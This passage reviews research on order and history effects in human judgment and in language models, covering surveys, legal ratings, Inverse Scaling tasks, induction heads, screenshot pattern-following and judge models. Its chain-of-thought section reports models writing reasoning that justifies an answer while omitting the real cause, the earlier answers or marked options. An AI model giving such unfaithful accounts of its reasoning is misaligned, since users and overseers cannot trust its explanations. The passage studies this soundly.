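Plain repetition explains the Gallup polls poorly as a group. It always moves the two ratings toward each other by equal amounts, so it can't produce the widening gap between Gingrich and Dole or the rise in both figures for racial hostility. Wang and colleagues had already tested a model of this kind. Kang reports that it predicts order effects proportional to the difference between the two yes-rates, but the correlation in the human data was only 0.04. The example still shows that a non-quantum process can satisfy the equality,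 so the equality alone can't be evidence that judgment is quantum. Wang and colleagues had challenged others to find a suitable account in ordinary probability theory, and *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* discusses a class of repeat-choice models in response.

The quantum model also conflicts with some data on how people estimate probabilities. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, by Costello and Watts, examines estimates such as the chance that a day will be cold, rainy, or both. The chances of "cold and rainy" and "cold and not rainy" should add up to the chance of "cold", and the same rule applies to "rainy". In three sets of estimates, both sums were too high, by between 0.20 and 0.43 on average. The quantum model requires one of the two excesses to be zero, whichever event the person considers first. Costello and Watts prefer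 a model in which people count remembered examples and sometimes miscount, and they say that adding priming to it also yields the QQ equality.

Another dispute is about asking a question twice. People usually repeat their answer to a question even when another question has come in between, and *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) argues that the standard quantum model can't explain both this and order effects. If answering B swings the arrow off A's axis, a second answer to A should be uncertain again. Busemeyer, who co-wrote that paper, later tested this with Wang on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reports that the results supported the quantum prediction. This is a better test than the equality, because the result would not be expected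 if people simply repeated their answers.

### The same test on a language model

Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten were old survey pairs with their original wording. Three had the names changed, such as Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the original results. The other five were new, such as whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

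Kang didn't have to poll the model many times, because an open model's probabilities for the next token are available directly. The procedure for each pair was:

1. Ask question A and record the probability of each of the two answers.
2. Write one of those answers into the conversation as the model's reply, ask question B, and record the probabilities again.
3. Go back and do the same with the other answer to A.
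4. Weight the two branches by the probabilities from step 1, which gives the chance of every combination of answers.
5. Repeat everything with B first.

Armstrong's experiment also works by writing the first answer into the history. For most pairs, the model had to reply "A" or "B", and a short key above each question showed which letter stood for which answer. Kang ran each of these pairs twice, swapping the letters the second time.

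By Kang's criterion, the equality failed on 13 of the 18 pairs and held on 5. Kang counts a pair as *saturated* if the model put more than 99% probability on one answer in over half of the measurements. Because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, the failures are weak evidence that the model, unlike people, breaks the rule.

A poll's percentages come from people who disagree with one another. When a model gives one answer with near certainty, its two answers differ either almost always or almost never, so the comparison between orders depends on a few all-or-nothing flips. One pair of questions passed the test even though each question's yes-rate differed by 39 points depending on whether it was asked first or second. The model's two answers never differed in either order, so the equality held as 0 = 0. Many mechanisms could produce that result, including copying the first answer every time.

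The choice of letters mattered about as much as anything in the questions. For Clinton and Gore, the disagreement rates in the two orders differed by 56 points with one assignment of letters and by 92 points in the opposite direction with the letters swapped. Averaging the two gives a difference of 18 points, which is far from either result. Swapping the letters changed whether the equality held for four of the 13 pairs that used them.

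Kang also told the model to answer as an average adult American survey respondent would have in the year of the original poll. This changed many of the answers, but 7 of the 8 pairs that Kang tested this way remained saturated. All of these results come from one small model, with its written reasoning switched off and a single forced-choice format, and Kang does not generalise beyond this setup. They show that the model's answers depend on order but not why, and the pass or fail verdicts add little to that.

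### Evidence in a criminal case, with and without an interim verdict

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate a defendant's guilt in six simplified Polish criminal cases. The scale ran from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), which allowed finer answers than a forced yes or no. Each case had a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence, and the experimenters varied which came first. In a random half of the trials, the model also rated guilt after the first part. Each model completed 720 trials, each in a new session. The comparison group was 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

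| Mean final guilt rating | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of innocence last, one rating | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Evidence of innocence last, after an interim rating | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Evidence of guilt last, one rating | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Evidence of guilt last, after an interim rating | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the evidence that came last. When they gave a single rating, moving the evidence of guilt to the end raised the score by 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. This is only loosely related to the order effects in the polls, which come from the order of questions. The interim rating is closer to those effects because it is an earlier question that has already been answered.

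In people, giving an interim rating pushed the final rating further toward the latest evidence, lowering it by 0.54 when that evidence pointed to innocence and raising it by 0.39 when it pointed to guilt. If the interim ratings followed the evidence people had seen by then, this effect moved the final ratings away from the earlier answers. GPT-4o rated the defendant guiltier in both cases after giving an interim rating, by 0.70 and 1.27. GPT-5.2's final rating changed by 0.33 when the evidence of guilt came last and hardly at all otherwise.

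Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own interim rating. Anchoring could explain the rise when the evidence of guilt came first, since the interim rating was presumably high. It fits badly with the larger rise when the evidence of innocence came first, because a low interim rating should have kept the final one down. They note that a control in which the model answers an unrelated question halfway through would help to settle this, but they did not run one.

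They also tried three changes to the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its sensitivity to evidence order by 0.32 points, from about 1.5. The same instruction made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled its sensitivity, from about 0.4 points to 0.8. None of the instructions removed the order effect in either model. The models could not write out their reasoning before giving the rating, so the experiment does not show whether that would help.

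### Models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents, which is much cheaper. They often take the model's probability of saying yes as an estimate of the share of people who would say yes. Kang's result is a serious problem for this method, because a probability of 99.9% on one answer would give an estimate that almost everyone in a country agrees.

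Asking the model to play an average respondent doesn't fix this, and perhaps it shouldn't. If 68% of Americans trusted Gore, the average American, as a single person, trusted Gore, so a model that knew the poll result could answer yes every time and still be following its instructions. Drawing many answers from the same model only reproduces that model's probabilities. Kang suggests using many different personas or several models instead, so that the variation comes from differences between respondents, as it does in a poll. A study that uses personas also needs to report the results for each one, because order effects in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

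Kang cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews and found that almost all of the models favoured whichever answer came last. Question order adds a separate difficulty. A researcher can prevent one question from affecting another by asking each in a new session. But people in a real survey hear the earlier questions, so a simulation that removes the influence of those questions would predict 50% for Clinton, whereas Gallup got 57% when it asked about Gore first.

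Keeping the questions in one session is no better if the model's order effects differ from people's. GPT-4o was about as sensitive as people to the order of the evidence, but an interim rating raised GPT-4o's final score in a case where it lowered people's. Someone using GPT-4o to decide whether to include an interim question in a questionnaire would have got the direction of the effect wrong half the time.

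## Worked examples that all have the same answer

In the polls and the criminal cases, the history was a single earlier answer. Developers often give a model a longer history by putting several solved examples in the prompt before the question. If the examples all have the same answer, they are much like Luchins's practice puzzles, except that the model reads the solutions instead of finding them.

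The best-known tests of this kind come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven prize-winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries.

### Repetitive Algebra

Of the winning tasks, Tom Tseng's Repetitive Algebra looks most like the water jars. Each prompt contains ten solved equations and an eleventh for the model to solve. The first nine have the same answer and the tenth has a different one. One of the prompts runs like this:

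| Place in the prompt | Equation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 73 = a + 34 | 39 |
| Example 2 | −38 = a + −77 | 39 |
| Examples 3 to 8 | six more of the same kind | 39 |
| Example 9 | −11 = a + −50 | 39 |
| Example 10 | 5 = c + −30 | 35 |
| Target question | −11 = c + −50 | 39 is right, 35 is the expected mistake |

The scoring compares only the probabilities the model gives to 39 and 35. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the model favours the answer to the last example.

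The practised rule gives the wrong amount on Luchins's water-jar puzzle 9, but here the run's answer is correct, so a model could get full marks by repeating the most common answer without doing any algebra. A mistake on this task shows that the model copied the most recent answer, which researchers call *recency bias*, not that it continued the run. To match the water-jar test, the task would have to leave out the tenth example and end with an equation whose answer isn't 39.

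In *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* (2022), Tseng points out that a user may lead a model to the same answer many times, for instance by rephrasing a question to check the model's confidence. He worried that this might make the model "more stubborn or more inaccurate in subsequent tasks". His task can't detect stubbornness, because a stubborn model would pass. Experiments that give a judge model a long run of yes or no verdicts test for this effect more directly.

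McKenzie and colleagues reasoned that accuracy would fall as models got larger if small models copied the most common answer and large ones copied the most recent. They describe the trends they found as "very mixed". Accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, in DeepMind's Gopher and in Anthropic's models of the time. In Meta's OPT models, and in versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers, it mostly rose, or fell and then rose. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

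### Breaking a pattern and judging a bet

Tomasz Korbak's entry, Pattern Match Suppression, instructs the model to complete a series of six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly. The first five are A, B, A, B, A, so the right answer is another A. The pattern comes from a line of symbols rather than from earlier questions, but the instruction resembles Luchins's warning to his solvers not to be blind. The instruction is a little vague about what counts as unexpected, though the human checkers agreed with the intended answer every time.

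Hindsight Neglect, by an anonymous entrant, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In the target question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, so on average the bet loses him

$$0.94 \times 50 - 0.06 \times 5 = 46.70 \text{ dollars}$$

In the target question, David takes a bet with bad odds and happens to win. The right answer to whether he should have taken it is still no. However, in the ten solved examples before this question, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so judging a bet by its odds gives the same answers as judging it by its outcome. The target question is the first on which these two rules disagree.

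In some ways this is a better counterpart of the water jars than Repetitive Algebra. The examples teach a method that works ten times and then gives the wrong answer. The answers vary between yes and no, so the model can't make the mistake just by repeating a word.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model on the contest's tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest.

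| Accuracy of PaLM, by number of parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Hindsight Neglect shows what Wei and colleagues call *U-shaped scaling*, where accuracy falls as models grow and then recovers. Six of the eleven tasks had this shape. Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that each task contains an easier "distractor task". On this account, the smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they consistently get the real question wrong. The largest models can do the real task.

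The explanation fits Hindsight Neglect well but Repetitive Algebra badly, because the smallest PaLM model already scored far below chance on Repetitive Algebra. It copied the last answer on most questions rather than guessing, and larger versions copied it less often.

On Pattern Match Suppression, PaLM models of every size continued the pattern almost every time, despite the instruction. When Wei and colleagues showed the models one example with its reasoning written out and let them reason before answering, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 52.2% in the largest model and from 0.0% to 87.1% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The same change lowered the largest model's accuracy on Repetitive Algebra from 79.3% to 64.5%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since the model now had to write out the exact answer, with no second option to compare it against.

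### Why a model continues a run

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Much of that text is repetitive: items in a list share a format, values in a table column share a unit, and a name that appears once in a story is likely to appear again. Continuing these patterns therefore improves the model's predictions, so training strengthens the parts of the network that do it.

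One such part is a pair of *attention heads*, components that, at each token, give weight to some earlier tokens and copy information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two heads, which are in different layers, work together to copy. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

1. The first head has attached to every token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat".
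2. At the second "cat", the other head looks for a token that carries this record and finds "sat".
3. It raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The second head is the *induction head*. It works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so the model hasn't just memorised common phrases. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because the second "cat" can't be matched to "sat" until the first layer has recorded, at "sat", that the previous token was "cat".

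Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads, and looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed early on, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledge that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

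A later paper, *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), examined the induction heads in Llama 2 7B. The heads attended strongly to an item that the text went on to repeat, but did not do so in a control text. Strong attention doesn't prove that a head caused the output.

Literal copying could explain the mistake in Repetitive Algebra. The prompt ends with a question about the value of c, and the only earlier question about c has the answer 35. An attention head that matches exact tokens would raise the probability of 35, while one that treats a and c as interchangeable would match nine answers of 39 and one of 35. Copying can't explain Hindsight Neglect so easily, because the model has to infer a rule that links outcomes to answers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads, which represent the task that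 the examples demonstrate. The two mechanisms are correlated, so a model may well use both on the same prompt.

#### The same thing as an inference

Induction heads are an account of the machinery. Bayes' rule gives an account of what the machinery might be approximating, as it did for the rhyming quiz. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 1% of question series all the answers are the same, and that in the others each later answer has a 10% chance of matching the first. After $n$ matches,

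$$P(\text{all the same} \mid n \text{ matches}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^{n}}$$

| Answers that match the first | Probability that all are the same | Chance that the next one matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

The last column adds the two ways the next answer can match: the whole series has the same answer, or it doesn't and the next answer matches by coincidence.

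The solver can also use the content of the next question. Suppose a solver has seen four matches, works out the next answer and gets something different from the run. Either the run has ended or the solver has made a mistake. The chance that the run ends here is a little under 1%. If the solver gets one sum in twenty wrong, a mistake is about six times as likely as the run ending, so the solver should give the run's answer. If the solver gets only one in a thousand wrong, the run ending is about nine times as likely as a mistake, so the solver should give the answer they worked out.

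A model can stop making pattern-continuation errors by getting better at the questions, without becoming any less sensitive to patterns. Such a model should still make these errors on questions it finds hard.

There is some evidence that models make inferences of this sort. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 models a series of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. They then measured how much probability the models put on the 3 of 64 possible six-flip continuations that kept to the pattern. After a few flips the output looked random, but as the series grew it switched sharply to repeating the pattern. When they asked whether the flips came from a random process, the answers switched in a similar way.

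Bigelow and colleagues take the sharpness as a sign that the model settles on one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over several. That is possible, but averaging can also produce a steep change. The last column of the table is an average, and it rises from 18% to 92% in two steps. With coin flips, each further match only doubles the odds, so averaging should produce a slower change there, which gives their reading some support.

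### Labels in GPT-3 and the prompts that always answered A

Researchers had noticed before the contest that solved examples can sway a model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative after four labelled examples. Reordering the same examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They found two causes that concern the history. *Majority-label bias* is a tendency to give the most common answer in the examples. In a test of factual knowledge, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. *Recency bias*, a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt, may be stronger. After three positive examples and then one negative, the smallest GPT-3 they used called nearly 90% of reviews negative. Repetitive Algebra also has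 a run of examples with the same answer, followed by one exception.

The inference account explains majority-label bias quite easily, but it hardly explains recency bias. Three positive reviews followed by a negative one are, if anything, weak evidence that the next review is positive. Inferring "negative" would make sense only on the assumption that labels come in blocks and a negative block has just begun. It seems more likely that the model is simply copying from nearby text.

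Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples mostly shifted all the model's scores in one direction. For one prompt, the model rated so many reviews as probably positive that it often got negative ones wrong. But it could still tell good reviews from bad ones, since its accuracy would have been 94% if the researchers had required a probability of 68%, instead of 50%, before counting an answer as positive.

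To correct the model's bias toward one label, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", which gives the model nothing to judge, and recorded the probability it gave each label. After one negative and one positive example, the model assigned "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. For each real review, they then divided the probability of each label by the probability of the same label on "N/A", and chose the label with the larger result. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

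In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested a simpler sequence, in which the right option in every multiple-choice example was A. They then asked the models a new question and let them reason in writing. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the models wrote reasoning that justified A. A reader would have found an argument about the question and no mention of the earlier answers.

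A year later, Chua and colleagues found that always-A examples no longer swayed GPT-3.5 enough to be worth measuring, and that Repetitive Algebra didn't affect it when it reasoned in writing. But when they put a black square beside the right option in each example and beside a wrong option in the target question, the model chose that wrong option 64% of the time, against 12% without the squares. Hindsight Neglect still raised the rate of wrong answers by 34 percentage points, compared with examples in which outcome and odds were unrelated. They checked 70 of the original model's answers by hand for these two biases, and none mentioned the squares or the pattern of outcomes.

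GPT-3.5 was therefore no longer misled by one kind of run, but others still had a large effect on it. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reason in the same way whether or not a user had suggested an answer. This cut the effect of the squares from 52 points to 21, although the training included no squares. In a control model given the same amount of training without the suggestions, the effect also fell, to 34 points.

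### Cured, or moved to harder material?

The problem has largely disappeared on the contest's own tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave them to three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most scores on Repetitive Algebra and Hindsight Neglect were nearly perfect, however long the models reasoned. On Pattern Match Suppression, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with more reasoning.

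These results have two weaknesses as evidence that the problem has been fixed. The contest's questions had been public since 2022, so the models may have been trained on them. The questions had also become very easy for models. A reasoning model almost never gets −11 + 50 wrong, so by the calculation above, the run of identical answers should not change its answer, whether or not it still detects the pattern. A stricter test would use questions that the model often gets wrong in the isolated condition.

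Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, come closer to that with pictures. They took 30 web pages that contain a repeated element, such as a column of identical boxes or a menu, and changed the size of one element to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the others. They gave a model a screenshot and the page's code, which listed the size of every other element as 100% and left the changed one blank. The model had to fill in the blank with a multiple of ten. They tested five models in March 2026.

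| Share of answers | Right size | 100%, like the others | Another wrong size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a box, mean of five models | 21% | 70% | 9% |
| Width of a box, GPT-5.3-Codex | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Size of text, mean of five models | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Size of text, GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 71% | 16% |

The models followed the pattern more when the difference was harder to see. They answered 100% about half the time for boxes at 80% of the normal width, and 82% of the time for boxes at 110%. Covering parts of the screenshot with random rectangles also raised the average slightly. The inference account predicts this for a solver that can't rely on its own reading, and noise similarly increased the pull in Higashi's networks.

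Inaccurate measurement alone wouldn't produce these results, because it should spread a model's errors around the true size. For boxes at 80%, the models should have answered 70% or 90% more often than 100%, but 100% was the more common answer.

Still, Nguyen and colleagues did not test the models on one box in isolation, or on a page where the other boxes differ in size. A width of 100% is very common in web code, so a model that can't judge the width might answer 100% even with no pattern in view. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to continue the pattern, since it told them that the goal was to "recreate" the pattern in the design. The figures are therefore an upper limit on pattern-continuation errors, and the true number is unknown.

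With those reservations, the problem seems to have moved rather than been cured. The models no longer followed runs of identical answers when they could easily work out the answer, but they did something very similar when they couldn't. Following the pattern is usually right for an unsure model, because most boxes in a column are the same width, but it gives the wrong width when a designer has widened one box on purpose.

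When the models reasoned more, they were less biased and more accurate, up to a point. ChatGPT-5.3 used no reasoning tokens on 806 of its 1,440 screenshots, and it answered "100%" on 93.2% of those. The share of "100%" answers was 40.8% when it used around 64 reasoning tokens and 39.7% when it used around 149. Its accuracy was 21.3% in both groups, compared with at most 6.8% when it didn't reason. GPT-5.3-Codex reasoned on every screenshot. Its accuracy rose from 20.8% in the group with the least reasoning to between 44% and 47.5% in the others, while its share of "100%" answers fell from 78.1% to about 40%. Because the models determined how much to reason, the screenshots in each group may differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the improvement.

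The other three models explained some of their answers. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated a box at about 118%, rounded this to the correct 120%, and then answered 100% because that fitted the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort 237 explained errors. In only 14.8% of them, the explanation noted the difference but the model still followed the pattern. In 59.1%, the explanation described the changed element as matching the others, and in the rest it argued from the code without describing the picture. Telling a model to rely on the picture might correct the first kind of error, but it would do little for the largest group, where the explanation reported no difference.

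## A judge model after a run of yes or no verdicts

A judge model is a language model that grades or approves work. When it judges many items in one conversation, it sees its earlier verdicts as it judges the next item. A model that has just rejected ten pieces of code might reject the eleventh because it rejected the others. Tom Tseng worried about this kind of stubbornness, but his algebra task could not detect it.

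Temkit tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones, using 12 models and three yes-or-no questions: whether some code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models judged every item in a new session and after 5, 10, 20 and 50 earlier turns about other items. The earlier verdicts were 90% no, 90% yes or evenly split. With the new session, this gave 13 conditions. Most models judged all 63 items ten times in each condition, which took 8,190 calls per model. The total for all 12 models was 84,088 calls.

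Temkit reports that history changed the probability of a no verdict by about five percentage points on average. The majority verdict changed in 15.3% of cells (a cell is one item judged by one model after one kind and length of history). Chance explains only some of these changes. A model that is undecided about an item may lean one way in ten tries and the other way in the next ten, but in about 88% of cells the model had given the same verdict all ten times when it judged the item in isolation.

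So history did change verdicts. It is much less clear that it changed them in the direction Temkit describes.

### More yeses, whatever the history

Temkit's score measures the order effect on one verdict, which is how much more often the models gave that verdict after a history than in isolation. The verdict is yes for mostly-yes histories and no for mostly-no and balanced ones, so a negative score after a mostly-no history means the models were less likely to say no than in isolation. The table converts the scores into changes in the share of yeses. Its last column comes from adding up the coefficients of Temkit's regression.

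| Verdicts in the history | Temkit's score | Change in yeses, all items | Change in yeses, borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% no | −0.113 | +11.3 points | +20.7 points |
| Half yes, half no | −0.101 | +10.1 points | +16.1 points |
| 90% yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +3.9 points |

The scores, as defined, mean that yes verdicts became more common after all three histories, most of all after those with mostly no verdicts. Yet Temkit writes that models shift toward the more common answer in the history, and that even a balanced history shifts them toward no. Either the definition of the score or the description of the results must be wrong.

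The rest of the paper is more consistent with the definition. One experiment, which did not use the score, measured how likely GPT-4.1 Nano was to begin its reply to the code question with "yes". The probability was 13% in isolation and rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. An appendix lists five forum comments, one of which begins "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard". GPT-4.1 Nano called each comment inappropriate ten times out of ten in isolation, but appropriate ten times out of ten after ten mostly-no turns. Temkit also describes Qwen3 4B as contrarian because its score is positive, although by the definition a positive score means going along with the history.

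The sign of the effect appears to have been reversed in the write-up. An older summary in Temkit's repository still has the heading "Assimilation, not contrast". The repository also includes the parsed verdict for each reply and the kind of history that came before it, so anyone can check the direction by counting the yes verdicts after each kind of history.

If the direction in the table is right, several of the paper's conclusions have to change. The five-point average is the mean of the three scores, two of which are falls in no verdicts and one a rise in yes verdicts, so their opposite signs partly cancel. If all three are counted as changes in yes verdicts, the average change is about 9 points. Temkit's finding that negative history "pulls" about one and a half times as hard as positive history then holds only for the size of the change, which was larger after mostly-no histories.

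The results contradict the main claim, that models conform to their earlier verdicts. If they did, yes verdicts would be more common after mostly-yes histories than after mostly-no ones. They were less common, by 6 points overall and about 17 points on borderline items. I would not rely heavily on the 6-point difference, though.

 
Temkit's significance tests use scores whose sign flips between the two histories, so they don't test this difference.

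The latest version of the paper also sorts the results by whether the history's dominant verdict was right for the test item. Models appeared to move toward the history when it was right and away from it when it was wrong. A general rise in yeses would produce that pattern by itself. Yes is the right verdict on good items, so a rise in yeses there counts as moving toward a mostly-yes history, which is right, and away from a mostly-no history, which is wrong. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed after either history.

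Missing verdicts add some doubt. Temkit's software could not find a yes or no in 7.09% of the replies, often because the model had written that the answer depended on something. About two thirds of these replies came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. The share without a detected verdict was 9.7% in isolation but 6.3% after mostly-no histories, so the two conditions being compared lost different shares of their replies.

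Temkit recalculated the average twice, filling in the missing replies first to make the effect as small as possible and then to make it as large as possible. (The appendix swaps the descriptions of the two calculations, which is consistent with a reversed sign.) Each calculation changed the average score by roughly 5 points. A change of that size would not eliminate the rises of 10 and 11 points, but it might eliminate the 5-point rise after mostly-yes histories.

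### Verdicts or items?

Every verdict in Temkit's histories was correct, so a mostly-no history was also a series of terrible items, such as threats, code with security holes and deep-fried butter. A rude comment may look mild after several threats. This is the contrast effect that the study of asylum judges could not rule out, and it would explain why yes verdicts increased most after mostly-no histories. To separate the effect of the earlier verdicts from that of the earlier items, an experimenter could keep the items the same and change only the verdicts.

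Contrast explains the rise in yeses after mostly-yes histories less well, because only one item in ten in those histories was bad. Having any history of judged items may make models more lenient. The balanced histories support this, since they raised yeses nearly as much as the mostly-no ones did. So mixing good and bad items in a batch, which Temkit recommends when a new session for each item costs too much, would not restore the verdicts the model gives in isolation.

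Two other findings hold up better because they depend less on the sign. Verdicts moved about twice as much on items where a model's verdicts in isolation had been mixed as on items where they had been unanimous. Similarly, the regression showed large changes on borderline items and almost none on clearly bad ones. But "borderline" is partly a matter of opinion. Five outside raters all agreed on the category of only 41% of the items, and in 79% of the cells with items Temkit had labelled borderline, the model's verdict in isolation was unanimous.

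The effect was also about the same after 5 turns as after 50, both overall and within the mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. Temkit takes this as evidence against gradual updating. But in the Bayesian calculation for a run of identical answers, four matches were already nearly decisive, so the models may have done their updating before the fifth turn.

The position of the one-sided turns also made little difference. Temkit put five at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50 turns, and the scores on the code question ranged only from −0.36 to −0.39. Temkit concludes that any five such turns are enough to change verdicts. But a balanced history changes verdicts too, so the five turns may have added little.

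In all of these tests, Temkit supplied the earlier verdicts. In a smaller experiment, three models each judged all 21 items on a question in one conversation, so the history contained their own verdicts. With the good items first and the bad ones last, the share of no verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. The clearly bad items began at about that point, and a model with no memory of its verdicts would have rejected them too, so the rise does not show that earlier verdicts influenced later ones.

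### A judge that sees an earlier score

A judge may also see an earlier verdict on the item it is grading, such as when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and then returns it to the judge with the old score attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including that score.

Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a supposed previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt revealed this.

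| Judge model | Change in mean score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, though the drop for Llama 3.3 70B was tiny. The small rises in pass rate at the bottom of the table are within the margin of error.

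Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number seen beforehand. But all the earlier scores were low, so the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from general harshness toward a text that has already failed. If the cause is anchoring, an earlier score of 1 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9 does.

The evidence is mixed on how much an earlier score changes a judge model's next one. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 put 93% of its probability on a 5 when it was given no earlier score, and nearly all of it on a 4 when it was given one. The result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The researchers say that a control with an irrelevant number in place of the earlier score would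 help to separate the causes.

Their second experiment gives better evidence of a pull. It used 441 real cases from a system that sorts messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited. People had labelled every case, and an older classifier had got about half of them right. On the cases the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time when it judged them without the classifier's label, and 11.3% of the time when it saw that label.

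The researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label on the 219 cases that the classifier had labeled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the wrong label shown rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. That is 17 fewer correct answers and 16 more that matched the label shown. If GPT-4.1 had only become harsher or more confused, its new errors would have been spread over both wrong labels.

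A judge model could reasonably give some weight to an earlier verdict that appears genuine. But a second opinion is usually meant to be an independent check, and it is less useful if it partly copies the first.

Warnings had uneven results, as they did with Luchins's solvers. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, its accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. When they tested the same warning on a single summary, the score fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for a step-by-step analysis first increased the drop to 0.63 points.

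### Threshold priming

Search companies increasingly ask language models to grade batches of documents by their relevance to a query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether the first documents in a batch affect the grades of the rest. They compared batches that began with highly relevant documents to batches that began with less relevant ones.

The models graded four documents and then four more. On most topics, all the models tended to give the later documents lower grades when the first four were highly relevant. Researchers had already seen this effect in human graders. It is called *threshold priming*, and it occurs when good early documents raise the standard for later ones. With eight documents in each part, the effect persisted in every model except LLaMa2-70B, which gave the later documents higher grades after a highly relevant opening.

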